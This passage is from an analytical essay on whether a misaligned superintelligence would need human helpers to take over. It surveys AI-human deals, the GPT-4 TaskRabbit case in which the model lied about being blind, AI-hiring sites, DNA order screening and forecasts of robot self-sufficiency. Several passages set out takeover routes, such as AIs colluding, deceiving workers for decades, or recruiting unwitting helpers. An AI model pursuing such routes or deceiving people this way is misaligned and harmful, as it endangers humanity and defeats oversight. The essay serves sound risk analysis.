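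### What humans could offer

A misaligned AI might still prefer a deal with humans if they offered enough. Several people debated this in July 2025 in the comments on Kokotajlo's post *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which misaligned AIs win the trust of companies and governments before killing nearly everyone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had argued that better defences could prevent such a clean victory.

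In the comments, Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AIs, said that several misaligned superintelligences would probably overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. A commenter called GideonF suggested that one of three might instead help humans defeat the other two, in return for 80% of the resources in reach. An equal split among the AIs would give it only a third. If both plans were equally likely to win, and the AI fully trusted its fellow AIs, it would get more on average by siding with humans if it thought they were more than about 42% likely to keep their promise.

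Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, thought humans had an advantage here because they can use legal institutions to make promises they intend to keep. AIs plotting a takeover are breaking the law and lying to seize power, which should make them wary of each other's promises, much as revolutionaries often turn on one another after winning. An AI that accepted the human offer could also inform on the others. Thane Ruthenis rejected the idea because humans can't enforce a deal with a superintelligence or verify any enforcement tool it gives them.

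Even if humans could prevent a takeover by credibly offering AIs a large share of all future resources, Finnveden put the chance that they would do so below 50%. He also thought AIs would try to ensure that each kept some bargaining power after the takeover instead of having to rely on promises. Davidson replied that a few people could make an offer without the agreement of all humanity, and that a modest payment might be enough for an AI with modest wants. Finnveden accepted the point about modest wants, but thought that a few individuals without government backing would struggle to give an AI lasting rights. Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would become good at finding useful deals, while humans might not.

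Human promises to AIs are not currently very credible. Developers routinely put AIs in invented situations to see how they behave, so an AI has reason to suspect that any offer is another test. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, who let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it disliked. In some versions they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than three-quarters of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objections to Fish did.

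Researchers have proposed several remedies. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* would have companies commit to rules that let AIs trust a genuine offer. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, suggests paying AIs for a fixed term of safe and useful work after people verify that the AIs behaved. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favors deals that both sides can complete and check soon, because these require less trust.

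All these deals suit an AI that doubts it could win. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to prefer, say, a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, so that they would choose a modest payment over a rebellion that might fail. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* likewise focuses on AIs too weak to have a good chance of taking over, since a stronger one might demand a substantial share of control over the future. These weaker AIs are also the ones most likely to need a government's help. A believable offer from their developers would give them less reason to seek that help from North Korea, but would do little to tempt a superintelligence that could already take over with the help of one deceived stranger.

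## Evidence on the points that divide the two views

How much human help an AI would need depends partly on facts that people can already check. AIs now hire people for odd jobs, DNA synthesis companies screen their orders, and forecasters have tried to estimate how long AIs will depend on human labour. All this evidence comes from AIs well short of superintelligence. A superintelligence could do anything today's AIs can, but nobody can infer its limits from their failures.

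### People who take jobs from AIs

The best-known early case dates from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. In one exercise, GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. OpenAI described the exchange in its technical report on the model. A researcher operated the websites for GPT-4, and the testers found the model ineffective at copying itself.

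The TaskRabbit worker was an unwitting helper of the kind Yudkowsky describes, and stayed unwitting only because the AI lied when the worker asked whether it was a robot. But the job was tiny, and the worker had no reason to think it could hurt anyone.

By 2026 an AI no longer had to pretend to be human to hire people. RentAHuman, a site where AI agents can hire them openly, launched that February. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, one early customer offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it, and another wanted someone to collect a registered package from a post office. The Decoder thought the site was probably a joke.

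Many people took the site seriously. By 20 February, it had reported 539,000 registered workers. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 jobs publicly visible that day. The jobs had drawn 50,953 applications, although the median pay was only $25 per worker.

It is less clear who was hiring. About a third of the jobs, 99 of them, came through channels meant for software rather than the ordinary website. A person can also use those channels, and an AI can use the website, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many customers were AIs. The site labeled 300 of the 303 customers as human, including all 99 that used the software channels, so its labels don't help. Mehta and Deshkumar conclude that workers have no reliable way to tell whether a person or an AI has hired them. Workers join the site expecting to work for AIs, but they may be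 wrong about a particular job.

There is also little evidence of how much work was done. One of the two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, did it and sent in a screenshot, but was never accepted or paid. The site listed 37 of the 303 jobs as completed, but had no record of filling a place for 35 of them. The company gives a more positive account on the website of Y Combinator, a startup investor, where it mentions picking up supplies and organising local events. It also has people record their household chores to train robots, which helps reduce the need for human workers.

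Some of the jobs were plainly dishonest, such as opening accounts in bulk or standing in for somebody else. Such dishonesty has little to do with AI. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found abuse in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, where the customers were people. They also tested seven simple rules for spotting suspicious jobs, which flagged 52 of the 303 with one false alarm. This result probably overstates how well the rules work, since they wrote them after classifying the same jobs by hand. Still, a site that checked its jobs could see patterns across hundreds of them, while each worker sees only his own. An AI that hired all its helpers through one site would give that site the chance to compare their jobs.

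A superintelligence would therefore have no trouble finding people willing to do tasks for it, but it might not be able to rely on them. The jobs on RentAHuman are mostly single errands, and a mistake in one does not spoil the next. A plan that needed thirty errands done in the right order, by people who didn't know which details mattered, would be a much harder test of their reliability.

### Checks on DNA orders

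In Yudkowsky's DNA story, the laboratories treat the AI's order as routine, which was always a simplification. DNA companies began checking orders and customers in the late 2000s. The larger ones formed a consortium with common rules, and major Chinese suppliers have since joined it. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that by 2024 the major companies commonly screened their orders, although practice across the industry was uneven.

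On 5 November 2026, the United States tightened its rules for buying synthetic DNA and the machines that make it. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy these products from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders with a tool that the government's standards agency has verified, confirm who its customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

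The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not bind people who receive no federal money. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole market, but neither has become law. Even so, American rules have some effect abroad, because foreign suppliers want American customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA and that domestic regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders.

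Britain relies on voluntary guidance for screening orders of synthetic nucleic acids. The UK science and technology department's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) recommends that suppliers verify customers, screen orders and report suspicious ones to the police if the customer doesn't answer their questions satisfactorily. British laws already control who may keep dangerous pathogens. Ministers have been considering a law on screening as well, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

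The European Union has no general screening requirement yet. The European Commission proposed one in December 2025, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. No binding global standard exists, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*.

It is hard to say how well the checks work overall. Mehta and Hopkins write that reliable methods for measuring what a screening tool can detect are only now emerging. The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). The industry presumably falls short of both goals today, but the goals don't show how far.

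Governments designed these checks with terrorists and careless researchers in mind, so even a good measurement of how often they stop such people would be a poor guide to how they would fare against a superintelligence. They matter to Yudkowsky's story mainly because they add people whose job is to ask questions. In the earlier example of ten jobs, each with an invented 1% chance of starting an investigation that ends the plan, the AI stays hidden about 90% of the time. If a check raises the risk at just one job to 20%, that falls to about 73%. Under the American policy, reports of flagged orders also go to federal authorities such as the FBI, which can compare them with other reports in a way that a lone helper suspicious of a parcel can't.

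Even perfect screening would not settle the argument, since Yudkowsky would expect a superintelligence to find another plan.

### Two forecasts of self-sufficient AI

Cotra thinks AIs would have to be self-sufficient, meaning able to keep going without human labour, before they could drive humanity extinct. In a 2026 conversation with Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, moderated by Collier, she said AIs were more likely than not to become self-sufficient within 10 years. Lee put the chance of this happening within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

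Lee's scepticism comes from reporting on robots. Six years earlier he had gone to see Starship's food-delivery robots. They worked well, and he wrote that they would probably soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human support staff and thin profits slowed their spread. Self-driving taxis have also been slow to spread, even after the technology worked.

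Robots that could replace people in general would be harder to build. Lee doesn't think today's humanoid robots have anything like a human hand, with its fine touch and precise movements. They also break down too often, whereas a human body can work for decades. Once somebody has a prototype that can do everything a person can, Lee expects making the 100 million or billion robots needed to take another 10 to 20 years.

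Cotra pointed out that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. She thinks they are not very useful mainly because their software is poor, and she expects AI progress to fix that. If she is right, existing robots could become useful, and the main question would be how many there are.

If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and doubled production every year, and none wore out, there would be about 10 million after ten years and more than 100 million after fourteen. A tenfold disagreement about how many robots an AI needs would therefore shift the date when it had enough by only three or four years. Whether that kind of growth has begun matters much more. Cotra would extrapolate from it if it had. Lee objects that a robot that goes back to the factory after a week isn't worth buying, so the doubling could stall long before an AI had enough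 robots.

Lee's examples involve companies that had to make a profit and satisfy regulators. An AI that had taken over would have to do neither, and might accept robots that no business would buy. But it would still have to repair them. Lee's worry about durability therefore applies to a takeover better than his lunch-robot story does.

Cotra and Lee agreed on some of what to watch over the next few years. Cotra wants to see how quickly robotic hands improve and how many humanoids factories produce. Lee would also watch the price of the robots and how easy they are to repair. He expects companies to keep choosing specialised machines that do 95–99% of a job, with a person doing the rest. If robotics advanced quickly but few humanoids appeared, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential.

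### Knowledge that is not in the textbooks

Lee also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, it might take the rest of humanity decades to get the chip factories working again. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things that may never have been written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem. An AI that got rid of those people too soon would lose what they know.

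Cotra answered that companies would probably train AIs on this knowledge before any takeover, because chip production can't keep up with demand. Otherwise, she said, AIs might become good enough learners to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee agreed that more chip factories would be profitable, but doubted that automation would help much. He supposed that the routine work was mostly automated already, and that the remaining jobs require someone to understand why a machine has gone wrong.

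Cotra's second answer is more relevant to a superintelligence, which would presumably learn faster than any engineer. It would still need working machines to practise on and enough spare chips to keep running while it made mistakes. It could survive losing the engineers only if the existing chips outlasted the factory's recovery, for example if the chips lasted five years and the recovery took two.

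Cotra thinks AIs might become self-sufficient through small, partly biological machines that copy themselves before they could do so through robots, and she finds it hard to put a very low limit on the probability of this. Lee expects that enough smart AIs would eventually find a way, but thinks it might take decades. He noted that human cells repair themselves and that nobody can make such cells by ordinary manufacturing, just as aircraft designers still can't build a bird. Lee sees this as a reason robots may never quite match people. It also suggests why an AI might want to use biology instead.

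### One project against the wider economy

Robin Hanson raised a related objection in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might improve itself so quickly that it outgrew everyone else. Hanson replied that economies grow through many small improvements that come from different places and spread through trade and copying. A project that kept to itself would have to reproduce many of these improvements on its own, and would probably fall behind the economy it was trying to overtake.

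Present-day AI companies fit his description fairly well, at least in hardware. They depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for chips and, according to Cotra, are already straining its capacity. But Hanson's objection is less reassuring if the whole economy automates. An AI would not have to build its own mines and factories if the owners of existing ones had already replaced their workers with robots that the AI could control.

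### What the workers could demand

Cotra's few thousand workers would have far less bargaining power than Lee's tens of millions. Lee agreed that AIs could in principle run a society of people who followed instructions through earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything. But he said that if a thousand people were enough, the AI could immediately replace them with robots that broke down every week, and keep repairing the robots.

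Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to keep today's AIs running. She wants someone to map the whole process, from power stations to chip factories, and track how many of those people the AIs could lose without being affected. Once the AIs need only thousands or hundreds of people, she thinks a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could make a takeover possible.

Suppose an AI needs 1,000 people to follow simple spoken instructions. If they stopped work and demanded a share of the future, the AI could hire others. RentAHuman alone had more than 500,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening. The original workers would therefore have no bargaining power, and the AI would be close to the position Yudkowsky describes, even though it needed more than one person.

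If a misaligned AI needed 30 million people in mines, ports and power stations around the world, it couldn't replace them quickly, and its data centres would eventually stop if enough of them stopped work. It could try to coerce them, but it would then also depend on human guards until robots could do that job. It could try to win them over, and the practical way to do that might be through the governments and companies that already organise their work. That would be something like Shulman's deals with states.

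The AI could instead keep the people it depends on deceived, which may be easier than it sounds. The people who keep today's AIs running do it for wages, and no AI had to invent a cover story for each of them. They would probably carry on as long as nothing seemed wrong. Stopping work would help them only if they found out in time and enough of them acted together. So an AI could need millions of people without needing allies, but it would have to avoid being found out, perhaps for decades if Lee is right about robots.

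Skill also affects who could bargain. A few thousand chip engineers might have more leverage than a million porters, because replacing them would take years. If Lee is right about how much these engineers know, an AI could reduce its workforce to a few thousand people and still have to give some of them a good reason to stay.
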